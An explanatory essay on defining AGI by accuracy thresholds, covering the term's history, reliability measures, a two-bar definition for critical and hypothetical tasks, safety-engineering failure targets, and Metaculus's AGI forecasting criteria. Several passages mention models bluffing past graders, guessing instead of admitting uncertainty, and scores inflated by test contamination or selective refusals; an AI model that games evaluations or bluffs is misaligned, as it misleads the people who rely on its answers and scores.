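# Defining AGI by accuracy thresholds on critical and hypothetical tasks, and why the definitions and their dates are disputed

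## What it means to define AGI by a success rate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A definition by success rate is meant to make that idea checkable. Under such a definition, a system is AGI if it gets a stated share of a chosen set of tasks right, such as 75% or 99%. The exact wording matters because several companies name AGI as their goal and forecasters predict when it will arrive, and nobody can check their claims without knowing what counts as AGI.

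### From Gubrud's wording to OpenAI's charter

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about arms races. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He did not require the system to be conscious or modelled on the brain. He cared whether it could replace humans in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analyzing intelligence data or planning a battle.

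The term spread by a different route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and knew of no earlier use. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) dates the coinage to the mid-20th century, but gives no source. Goertzel had doubts about the term, because no real system is totally general and nobody has a clear idea what intelligence means outside abstract mathematics. His 2014 definition, quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025), requires a system to handle a variety of goals and tasks in a variety of settings, as well as problems that its creators did not anticipate.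 That last condition is hard to test with any fixed exam, because the creators can anticipate the questions once they are public.

The range of tasks in definitions of AGI has shrunk over the years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later proposal required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that people dropped physical tasks from their definitions because robots still handled objects poorly. She says AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

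OpenAI's charter of April 2018 narrowed the tasks in another way, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known definition today, but it includes no test, success rate or judge. OpenAI nevertheless commits in the charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but provides no way to recognize when AGI has been built. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, OpenAI's newer statement of its aims, keeps AGI as the company's mission but does not define it.

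### Why "most cognitive tasks" is not yet a test

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition as a system at least as capable as people "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Checking whether a system meets this definition requires a list of tasks, and the result depends on how the list divides them. Writing software could be counted as one task or nine hundred. If a list splits it into nine hundred tasks but counts negotiation, teaching and diagnosis as one each, a system that can only write software performs "the vast majority" of the list.

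The human standard is just as loosely defined. People differ in education, culture and the tools available to them, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because there is no agreed distribution of tasks, method of combining abilities, or budget of time and resources. People also fail at tasks that are trivial for any computer, such as large-scale arithmetic, so a person would not pass a strict test of generality either.

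*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for settling claims that AGI has arrived, makes much the same complaint about all definitions of the "better than humans at most tasks" kind. They don't specify a battery of tests, a rule for combining results or a condition for success. They also don't say which humans to compare against, so whoever makes the claim can quietly choose a flattering group. The framework still rates these definitions as partly measurable, because anyone can check whether a system did a particular task, even though the definitions don't set the boundary for AGI. That diagnosis seems right, and it explains why Stanford HAI's glossary entry, *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, lists the lack of an accepted test among the reasons that claims of AGI are hard to verify.

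### What an operational definition adds

An operational definition names the test and the result that would settle whether a term applies. The idea goes back to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). Taken strictly, this means that two AGI exams with different questions would define two different concepts with the same name. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that nobody could take Bridgman's claim literally (passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page for *Cumulative Record*, chapter 28). A looser version is enough here, in which the test stands in for the concept and people can still argue about how well it does so.

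Defining AGI by a success rate lets two people who disagree about the nature of intelligence agree on whether a system passed, though both may still think the test missed the point. The clearest example uses a profit threshold instead of a success rate. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites reporting from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could largely check that condition, but a company could meet it with a narrow product that sold well, and a broadly capable system given away free would never meet it.

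A definition that uses a success rate has to settle five matters, whether or not its author mentions them:

1. Which tasks the system faces. Gubrud's examples include flying an airplane, and a definition confined to work at a computer leaves that out.
2. Who or what serves as the comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, METR's briefing uses an expert, and other authors have used the average person. An author can also leave people out and set a fixed score.
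3. What success rate is enough, and over how many attempts. A system that solves a problem once in ten tries can do it in one sense and cannot in another.
4. How the results on different tasks combine into one verdict.
5. Who judges. This covers who marks the answers and who gets to see the questions beforehand. Science News reports that OpenAI helped to pay for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while it was developing o3, one of its models.

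OpenAI's charter roughly defines the tasks ("economically valuable work") and is vaguer about who the system is compared with ("humans"). For the share of tasks, it gives only the word "most". It doesn't specify a success rate or who judges success.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of attempted tasks that a system gets right. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give the usual formula, there for software tools that a model has to call correctly:

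$$\text{Acc} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{tasks}}}$$

Reliability is how dependably the system succeeds across repeated runs, changed conditions and long use, and accuracy does not capture all of it.

Two hypothetical systems each read the same hundred invoices, of which ninety are typed and ten are handwritten. The steady system always gets the typed invoices right and the handwritten ones wrong. The erratic system has a 0.9 probability of getting any invoice right, regardless of the type of invoice or the result of earlier runs. Both have an accuracy of 90%. If each system reads all the invoices five times, the steady system gets ninety right on all five runs, while the erratic system gets only about fifty-nine right on all five, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

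*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a score called outcome consistency. If a system gets a task right on a share p of its runs, that task scores (2p − 1)², and the system's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds on half its runs. The steady system therefore scores 1. The erratic system scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, based on its true success rate of 0.9 on every invoice.

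In an office the difference is large, because a manager can send handwritten invoices to a clerk and leave the typed ones to the steady system, whereas somebody has to check all hundred from the erratic system. The steady system also has drawbacks. Its advantage depends on someone having noticed that it fails on handwriting, and it scores perfectly for consistency even on the invoices it always gets wrong. If the handwritten invoices are the largest, it may be the more expensive system. The erratic system improves with a second try if someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, while the steady system will fail on handwriting however often it runs.

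Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The others are robustness (whether performance holds up when someone rewords the request or a tool breaks), predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (used narrowly to mean how much harm failures cause). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of general assistant questions, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, and outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, are a narrow base. Still, these results make it hard to treat a 90% score as a description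 of how a system behaves.

Outsiders often cannot tell what kinds of questions a model with a 90% score gets wrong. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained to Science News that many developers publish a single accuracy figure for each benchmark, without showing which questions the model missed.

### Two ways to add up the parts

Whether a system meets an accuracy threshold can depend on how its scores are combined. Suppose a test has two parts and a threshold of 75%, and a system scores 100% on one part and 60% on the other. Averaging the scores gives 80%, so the system passes, because its strength in one part makes up for its weakness in the other. The same system fails if it must reach 75% on each part separately.

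The more parts a test averages, the less a low score on any one of them lowers the mean. With four parts and a required mean of 75%, a system can score 100% on three and zero on the fourth and still pass, which is a strange result for a definition of *general* intelligence.

The pass-every-part rule errs on the strict side, because each added part is another chance to fail. A system with scores of 99, 99, 99 and 74 fails a 75% minimum despite a mean of almost 93. Luck also matters more. A system whose true success rate is 80% on each of five 20-question parts will get fewer than 15 answers right on a given part about one time in five. It will therefore pass all five only about a third of the time, even though its true rate is above the minimum on each. Anyone who adopts this rule needs long tests or several sittings to reduce the effect of luck.

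Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but treat safety as a separate hard constraint. They argue that an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. *A Definition of AGI* includes a single "AGI Score" for convenience, but warns that it could mislead and recommends reporting the full profile of abilities alongside it.

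### Critical and hypothetical tasks

A definition based on success rates need not set the same bar for every task. It could require near-perfect results where mistakes are dangerous and accept less elsewhere. A critical task here is one whose result somebody acts on and where an error does serious harm, such as setting a drug dose, moving a customer's money or deleting files from a live database. A hypothetical task is open-ended, speculative or imagined. Nobody acts on the answer directly, and often there is no agreed correct answer, as when someone asks how Europe would have developed without the printing press.

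Neither "critical" nor "hypothetical" has a settled meaning in the literature, and none of the definitions of AGI quoted above divides tasks this way. The nearest established usage comes from safety engineering, where regulators set numerical thresholds. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵. Those figures apply to a particular system in a particular use, and do not classify questions as critical or hypothetical. A question's wording is probably not enough to classify it, because "What dose should this patient get?" is hypothetical in a classroom exercise and critical on a ward.

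A success rate is also hard to establish for hypothetical tasks, because they have no answer key. A rate of 80% means that graders approved of 80% of the answers, and different graders might have approved of 60%.

Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with a system's autonomy. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so the assistant can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. Nobody checks the work of an unattended customer-service system in this way. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable for unattended customer service. The argument for requiring higher accuracy on critical tasks is also based on the harm done by errors that nobody catches.

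## A definition with two bars, built step by step

No published definition of AGI appears to set one success rate for critical tasks and another for hypothetical ones, so the version below, with bars of 99.9% and 80%, is only an illustration. The definitions that forecasters use tend to apply the same standard to every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of that field, describes OpenAI's definition and a stricter one called "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which requires a system to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other definitions in the survey are based on how much AI speeds up AI research, or on its effect on the whole economy. None of these requires a higher success rate where an error would do more harm. A blog post, *The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly*, comes closer by tying the reliability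 a system needs to the length of the task and the user's tolerance for error, but it does not set separate rates for critical and hypothetical tasks.

The illustrative definition runs as follows. A system is AGI if, on a broad set of cognitive tasks that testers fix in advance:

1. it gets at least 99.9% of the critical tasks right with nobody checking its work, and
2. graders accept at least 80% of its answers to the hypothetical tasks.

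A system must meet both conditions. One that gets 99% of critical tasks right fails, however well it speculates about history. This is the pass-every-part rule with only two parts, and the definition still averages accuracy within each part. If drug doses make up a twentieth of the critical tasks, a system could get 98% of the doses and all the other critical tasks right, and its overall accuracy on critical tasks would be 99.9%.

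The two classes also leave out many ordinary tasks. A tourist who orders lunch from a machine-translated menu acts on the translation, so the task isn't hypothetical, but a mistake would do her little harm, so it isn't critical either. Working out where the bars come from shows how to treat such tasks.

### Deriving the bars from costs

Suppose people use a system's output without reviewing it. A correct result brings a gain B, an error brings a loss L in the same units, and the system is right with probability p. The average result per task is then

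$$pB - (1-p)L$$

Leaving the task undone brings zero. Acting without review therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If an error loses 999 times as much as a success gains, the bar is 999/1000, or 99.9%. If an error loses four times as much, the bar is 4/5, or 80%.

Suppose a pharmacy gains $10 each time a system sets a dose correctly and loses an average of $9,990 each time it sets one incorrectly. At 99.9% accuracy, the pharmacy breaks even over a thousand doses, gaining $9,990 from the 999 correct doses and losing $9,990 on the wrong one. At 99% accuracy, it gains $9,900 from the 990 correct doses and loses $99,900 on the ten wrong ones.

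The formula gives every task its own bar. A mistranslated menu might do about as much harm as a good translation does good, which puts the bar at 50%. If an error does 99,999 times as much harm as a success does good, the bar is 99.999%. The definition simplifies this continuous scale to two bars, and the harm-to-benefit ratios behind them, 999 and 4, are assumptions.

The 80% figure is the harder of the two to defend. Nobody acts directly on the answer to a hypothetical question, so L has to stand for something vaguer, such as the time a reader wastes on a bad argument or the false belief she forms from it. It's hard to say why this loss should be four times the gain from a good answer, rather than equal to it or ten times as large.

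The formula also treats a loss the same way whoever suffers it. In the example, the pharmacy collects the $10 while a patient suffers most of the harm. If the pharmacy had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it would calculate a bar of about 99%, which would be correct for its own finances. For the bar to protect third parties, someone other than the user therefore has to estimate L.

Finally, the formula compares acting on the output with doing nothing, though often there is a third choice, which is to pay somebody to check. If a pharmacist catches every error at a cost of C per task, skipping the check pays only when

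$$(1-p)L < C$$

If a check costs $1, the pharmacy should skip it only if the system is right about 99.99% of the time. By the same reasoning, a check that costs a tenth of the gain raises the lower bar from 80% to 97.5%. The 99.9% and 80% bars are therefore too low wherever cheap, dependable checking exists, but they suit cases where the alternative to the system's answer is no answer.

### Failure targets in aviation and industry

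For decades, safety engineers have set numerical bars according to the consequences of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft system failures into five classes and permits a different rate for each. The table lists each class's main effects on people other than the flight crew and its permitted rate, taken from the FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

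| Class of failure | Effect on people aboard | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

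Starting from minor failures, each increase in severity cuts the permitted rate by a factor of 100. Passenger entertainment systems are in the top row, where nobody has to calculate a failure rate.

On this scale, 99.9% is a lenient standard for critical tasks. A system that does one task an hour and fails one in a thousand has a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour, which the FAA accepts for failures that cause physical discomfort. To match the rate the FAA accepts for catastrophic failures, a system working at the same pace would need a success rate of 99.9999999%.

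The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from rough estimates, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a target of one per ten million hours for all such failures together. Because adding up every hazard against that total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built under it, and under the rules that go with it, have been acceptably safe in service. A bar for AGI could start from equally rough guesses, but there is no comparable service record to justify keeping it.

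The 10⁻⁹ limit comes with two rules that matter as much as the number. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a manufacturer that meets 10⁻⁹ on paper still falls short if experience shows that the failure can happen. A plain accuracy threshold has no such rules, so a system could pass at 99.9% even if it made one error in every thousand tasks and each error killed someone.

The international standard IEC 61508 uses a related scheme for electronic safety equipment, such as emergency shut-down systems and railway signalling. An overview by the standard's publisher, IEC (2022), describes four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function makes a harmful event 10 to 100 times rarer, and a level 4 function makes it 10,000 to 100,000 times rarer. In the overview's example, a safety function with a risk reduction of 80 lengthens the average time between deaths from about ten years to about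 800. A protective device that stops 999 accidents out of 1,000 achieves a reduction of 1,000, which is the boundary between levels 2 and 3, so the 99.9% bar falls in the middle of the industrial scale.

The comparison works only for equipment that operates rarely. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, notes that engineers rate a safety function by its probability of failure on demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year. For functions used more often or continuously, they count failures per hour. An AI system that answers questions all day resembles the continuous kind, and a success rate per task doesn't show how many errors it makes in a day, which would be ten serious ones for a system that handles 10,000 critical tasks with 99.9% accuracy.

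### How many trials a high bar needs

A developer who claims 99.9% has to show it, and the number of trials needed grows quickly with the bar. Suppose a system's true failure rate is f and its trials are independent of one another. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on f is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

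$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. They need about 300,000 to show 99.999% accuracy and 14 to show 80%.

If an expert needs an hour to set and mark each task, 3,000 trials take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, and 300,000 take about 150 years. With one failure, the testers need about 4,700 trials rather than 3,000 to support the same claim, and with two they need about 6,300.

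Good systems can fail such a test by bad luck. A system with a true success rate of 99.99% has a tenth of the permitted error rate, but it will still make at least one mistake in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time. The answer key must also be very accurate. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will lose about 30 marks in 3,000 and score about 99%.

So far, all critical tasks have been pooled together, so strong results on some can mask a weakness in others. Showing 99.9% accuracy separately on drug doses, payments and file deletion takes 3,000 error-free trials for each. Testing twenty kinds of critical task this way takes 60,000 trials.

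Aviation uses more than trials to establish its strictest failure rate. One aircraft would take more than 340,000 years to complete three billion flight hours without a failure, and the FAA acknowledges that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. Manufacturers also control how they develop the system, with more rigour where a malfunction would be worse, and analyze how failures could combine. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present at most a thousandth of the time, and a second fault occurs once in a million flight hours. An accident needs both faults, so its rate is at most one per billion flight hours.

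An AI developer could try to reach high reliability in the same way, by having a second model check the first. If each misses 1% of errors independently, together they miss 0.01%. But models trained on much the same text probably share many of their mistakes, so the second check adds much less. The FAA makes manufacturers look for such common causes of failure before they multiply probabilities.

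### Why the trials must resemble real use

The 3/n rule applies only to the kind of task in the test. Suppose a system answers 3,000 questions about adult doses without an error, and a hospital then uses it on a ward where 2% of patients are newborns. If the system gets a tenth of the newborns' doses wrong, its overall failure rate on the ward is at least 0.2%, twice what the bar allows. If the testers had drawn their 3,000 cases from the ward's records, about sixty would have involved newborns, with six expected errors among them.

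Engineers write this requirement into their definitions. The IEC defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its functions "under all the stated conditions". The FAA expects equipment to work in turbulence, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and expects qualifying tests to be at least as severe as conditions in service. For a system that sets doses, the equivalent conditions might be misspelled drug names, missing patient weights and contradictory notes.

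Testers also have to know what the real conditions are. The IEC overview cites a British study of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. In 44% of them, the largest share, the primary cause was a specification that misdescribed or left out something the system needed to do. A developer who misunderstands a job in this way is likely to write the same misunderstanding into the tests, and the system will pass.

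The trials must also be independent. Three thousand rewordings of a hundred questions contain much less information than three thousand different questions. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from parts wearing out, from systematic failures, which include software errors. A systematic fault causes a failure whenever its trigger appears, so repeating cases that lack the trigger will never reveal it. Leaked questions also make trials less informative. Science News describes such contamination as a continual difficulty in testing for AGI, because a model's success on material from its training reveals little about how it handles new problems.

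The trials also have to use the same set-up as real use, including the harness, which is the software that feeds tasks to a model and passes on its actions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same test. AI developers also update their models often, and after a substantial update the 3,000 clean trials apply only to the old version. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, by comparison, the FAA expects at least a new review of how the change affects the safety assessment.

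### The same question in a classroom and on a ward

The same question about a drug dose can be hypothetical for a student doing an exercise and critical for a nurse filling a syringe. The system gives both the same answer, with the same chance of being right. If that chance is 95%, the system clears the bar for the student but misses it for the nurse. The bar seems to depend on how the answer is used, whereas AGI is supposed to be a property of the system.

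*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay sceptical of the whole concept, describes a similar mismatch. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects, but they have to define it by the properties of the system, and the effects depend heavily on the environment in which people use it. The essay concludes that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. Lassiter and Bent also report the principle that real-world deployment should not be a criterion for AGI, because legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of service.

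The best reply comes from industrial safety, where engineers set a threshold for a job and then check whether a device can meet it. The IEC calls the safety integrity level "a property of a safety function". One function in its overview, set at level 2, requires a valve to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. The same model of valve might need a different level in another plant, but whether it can meet level 2 in this plant is a fact about the valve. Testers could define a job for an AI system in the same way, with realistic patient records and no second reader, and run it in simulation. A score of 99.9% under those conditions would be a fact about the system, and no hospital would have to deploy the system to obtain it.

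This reply seems to work, but it removes much of the lower bar's purpose. Once dose questions are in the critical set, the student's version is redundant, because a system that gets 99.9% of them right will also get 80%. The 80% bar matters only for questions whose answers nobody would act on, and there may be fewer of these than it seems. For example, a historian's speculation about how a medieval city might have survived a plague could end up in a government's emergency plan.

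*The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly* goes further and drops the general question. It recommends asking instead at what task length and error tolerance a particular system is reliable enough to run unsupervised. That question is probably better for a hospital choosing software, but it leaves forecasters with no single event to predict.

### Accuracy without an answer key

Because graders' approval stands in for correctness on hypothetical tasks, the result depends on how the testers combine the graders' opinions. Suppose three graders each approve of an answer with probability 0.8, independently of one another. If an answer counts as correct when at least one grader approves, the system scores 99%. If two must approve, it scores 90%, and if all three must, it scores 51%. With the same answers, the system passes under the first two rules and fails under the third.

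Language models are cheaper graders, but Kalai and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such graders may occasionally mark incorrect bluffs as correct. Bluffs are even harder to catch on hypothetical questions, since a fluent answer about an imagined Europe contains few claims that a grader can look up.

Testers could reduce the problem by mixing the system's answers with answers from human experts and hiding which is which. If graders approve of only 70% of the experts' answers, then 70% is a better bar than 80%. Using the experts' approval rate as the bar corrects for graders who are harsh or lenient with everyone, but not for graders who all prefer confident prose.

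Another remedy is to use only hypothetical questions whose answers can eventually be checked, such as what will happen to bread prices if a harvest fails next summer. If the harvest does fail, the answers can be compared with actual prices. But these questions test forecasting, and a system could forecast well but have nothing sensible to say about the printing press. A fixed marking scheme, with points for correct dates and for considering alternative causes, has a similar drawback because it rewards whatever its author thought to list.

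Even with these remedies, the 80% and 99.9% figures measure different kinds of things. An error in a drug dose, which counts against the 99.9% figure, exists whether or not a grader notices it. The 80% condition is closer to a test of whether informed people find the system's reasoning acceptable, so a developer who reports the result should also publish the graders' instructions and how often the graders disagreed.

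### Raising the score by declining to answer

Accuracy counts only the tasks a system attempts, so a system can raise its accuracy by declining tasks it might get wrong. Suppose a system is certain and always right on 700 of a thousand dose questions, and right 90% of the time on the other 300. If it answers all of them, it makes 30 errors and scores 97%, which is below the critical bar. If it declines the 300, it scores 100% and passes, but nurses get no answer to 30% of their questions.

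Counting every refusal as an error creates the opposite problem. It lowers the cautious system's score to 70%, so a developer can get a higher score by making the system guess, even though this produces thirty wrong doses. Kalai and colleagues argue that common training objectives already push models to guess when they should admit uncertainty.

Their remedy is the cost rule from above in the form of exam marks. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs

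$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. The penalty is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at 90%. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, where its formula gives 3.) At 80% a mistake costs 4 points, and at 99.9% it costs 999, the same ratios of loss to gain as in the two-bar definition.

Under the critical penalty, the cautious system earns 700 points on the thousand questions. A system that answers everything earns 970 points and loses 29,970, for a total of −29,000. Under the hypothetical penalty, it loses only 120 points, and its total of 850 beats the cautious system's 700. The ranking changes because the doubtful answers are 90% likely to be right, which is above the hypothetical target but below the critical one. A system that can accurately estimate its chance of being right can do well under both penalties with the same policy of answering whenever that chance exceeds the target.

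Models do not necessarily learn this policy. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that earlier training methods, which reward correct answers and penalize errors, build in a single attitude to risk, so the model cannot become more careful when a user needs it to. Wu and colleagues tried putting the target in the prompt, but reported that their method did not teach models to behave differently at different targets. The 2026 paper presents a new training method intended to achieve this. The two-bar definition requires models to adjust to the target, since a model with one fixed attitude to risk will either answer too many critical questions or decline too many hypothetical ones.

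Penalties alone are not enough, because a system that declines every question scores zero and does no damage, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The definition therefore needs a minimum share of tasks that the system must attempt in each tier, say 95%. The FAA similarly has aircraft manufacturers include loss of a function, as well as malfunction, when they list possible failures. A warning light that never comes on counts as a failure in itself.

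How bad a refusal is depends on the situation. If staying silent costs D, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{L-D}{L+B}$$

If L is 999 times the gain and D is 100 times, the bar falls from 99.9% to 89.9%. A doctor with a dying patient and nobody to ask may reasonably act on an answer that is 90% likely to be right, but a pharmacist who can call a colleague should not.

### Who sorts the tasks

Someone has to decide which tasks are critical, and that decision can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system makes 3 errors on 6,000 of a test's 10,000 tasks and 600 errors on the other 4,000. If the 6,000 are labeled critical and the 4,000 hypothetical, the system scores 99.95% and 85% and passes. Moving a typical hundred of the 4,000 into the critical set adds about 15 errors to that set. The critical score drops to 99.7% and the system fails, although only 1% of the tasks changed labels.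 A developer could then make the system pass again by adding 12,000 easy critical tasks on which it makes no errors.

The dispute over labels is part of a wider one about which tasks count and which count for more. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, lists this among the points on which the definitions differ. Dividing tasks by harm adds a judgement about whose losses matter. IEC acknowledges such a judgement in its own field, where it defines tolerable risk by reference to "the current values of society".

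Aviation again has the most developed answer. Manufacturers do the first sorting themselves, which could let them cheat, but the FAA wants them to do it early in the design and in coordination with the agency. The written definitions of the classes are based on injuries and deaths. Some cases also have a default class. For example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing counts as catastrophic unless other FAA guidance specifically provides otherwise.

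AGI testers could copy most of this. They could publish the labels before any system takes the test, have people with no stake in the result sort the tasks, and treat a task as critical unless someone shows that nobody would act on the answer. They could also fix the number of tasks of each kind, which would stop a developer from padding the critical set with easy ones.

Aircraft certification still differs from defining AGI in two ways. An aircraft has a limited number of functions, so engineers can go through them one by one, while the uses of a general system have no obvious end. The FAA can also withhold certification from a manufacturer that misclassifies failures, but no body has comparable authority over the word "AGI". Even with that authority, regulators have revised the failure classes. The FAA's 1982 guidance had three classes, non-essential, essential and critical. A failure in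 the old "essential" class could now be major or hazardous, and the permitted rates for those classes differ by a factor of 100.

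## Metaculus's forecasting questions and their exam-style bars

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them, has two long-running questions on when AGI will arrive. Its administrators must rule that a system has qualified before they can score the forecasts, so they decide what counts as AGI for these questions. To rule fairly, they need resolution criteria, which are written descriptions of what would settle each question.

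Even a question about a single exam needs careful criteria. When Metaculus asked about the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, it excluded models trained specifically on the test's data. It accepted results from a published paper or a lab's official announcement, even if the lab had not released the model, and named a leaderboard to settle doubtful cases. Metaculus also has a resolution council for ambiguous or disputed outcomes, according to Longterm Wiki, an online AI reference.

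### Four tests for "weakly general AI"

A user called Anthony (2020) posted the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, called the weak question below. Metaculus (2023) gave "a stunning diversity of opinion" in expert surveys as the reason for the question, and hoped that forecasters could narrow the range. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, had no "weakly" in its title, so forecasters were once dating AGI itself by much the same tests.

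A single system has to pass all four, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI* summarizes along with those of the harder question:

1. A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which a program has to convince judges that it is the human.
2. A version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, with a score of at least 90%. These multiple-choice questions require everyday knowledge, typically to work out what a pronoun refers to.
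3. The mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system works from images of the pages, must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016), and may have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must explore all 24 rooms using only the screen and standard controls, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

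The system must also be "unified", so it must, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Metaculus describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. This understates the difficulty of the SAT test, since about three quarters of the students who take the SAT score below the required 75th percentile.

### Four harder tests for the "first general AI"

Matthew Barnett wrote the harder question, the strong question, in 2020, and a later list of AGI definitions nicknamed his version "Barnettian AGI". The wording that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* page copied in February 2026 describes the tests as things that at least some humans can do. Again, one system has to pass all of them:

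1. A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the human participants and expose the machine.
2. Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robot hardware.
3. An average of at least 90% across all tasks in MMLU.
4. At least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises. The system gets one attempt at each problem, and its program must pass every check.

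Metaculus used to also require at least 75% on every MMLU task. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, includes this floor, but Metaculus's February 2026 wording does not. Only the average across MMLU's 57 subjects now counts, so a system that scored 92% on 56 of them and 25% on the last, the score expected from blind guessing on four-option questions, would pass the exam with an average of 90.8%. Manifold promises to resolve its copy by the same criteria as Metaculus, so its written terms no longer match the ones that will decide its traders' bets.

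The criteria are also vague about how often a system must succeed. Metaculus requires a system that can "reliably" pass the two-hour Turing test, but accepts a single demonstration as proof. A system that passes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The administrators can reject a badly designed test, but they may never hear about a lab's failed attempts.

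### What systems have passed so far

In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had passed three of the four weak tests, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd questions and GPT-4 the SAT, with only the Atari game remaining. But the criteria require a single system to pass every test, and these are three different models. A newer model could probably pass all three, but somebody would have to run the tests and publish the results.

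*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an early OpenAI agent that operates a computer, argues that AI already satisfies the original intention of Metaculus's Atari test. Its author built a simpler platform game with graphics that Operator could recognize. Operator got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see itself moving, but it eventually finished the game after the author explained what was happening. This is weak evidence, since the Metaculus test doesn't allow simplified graphics.

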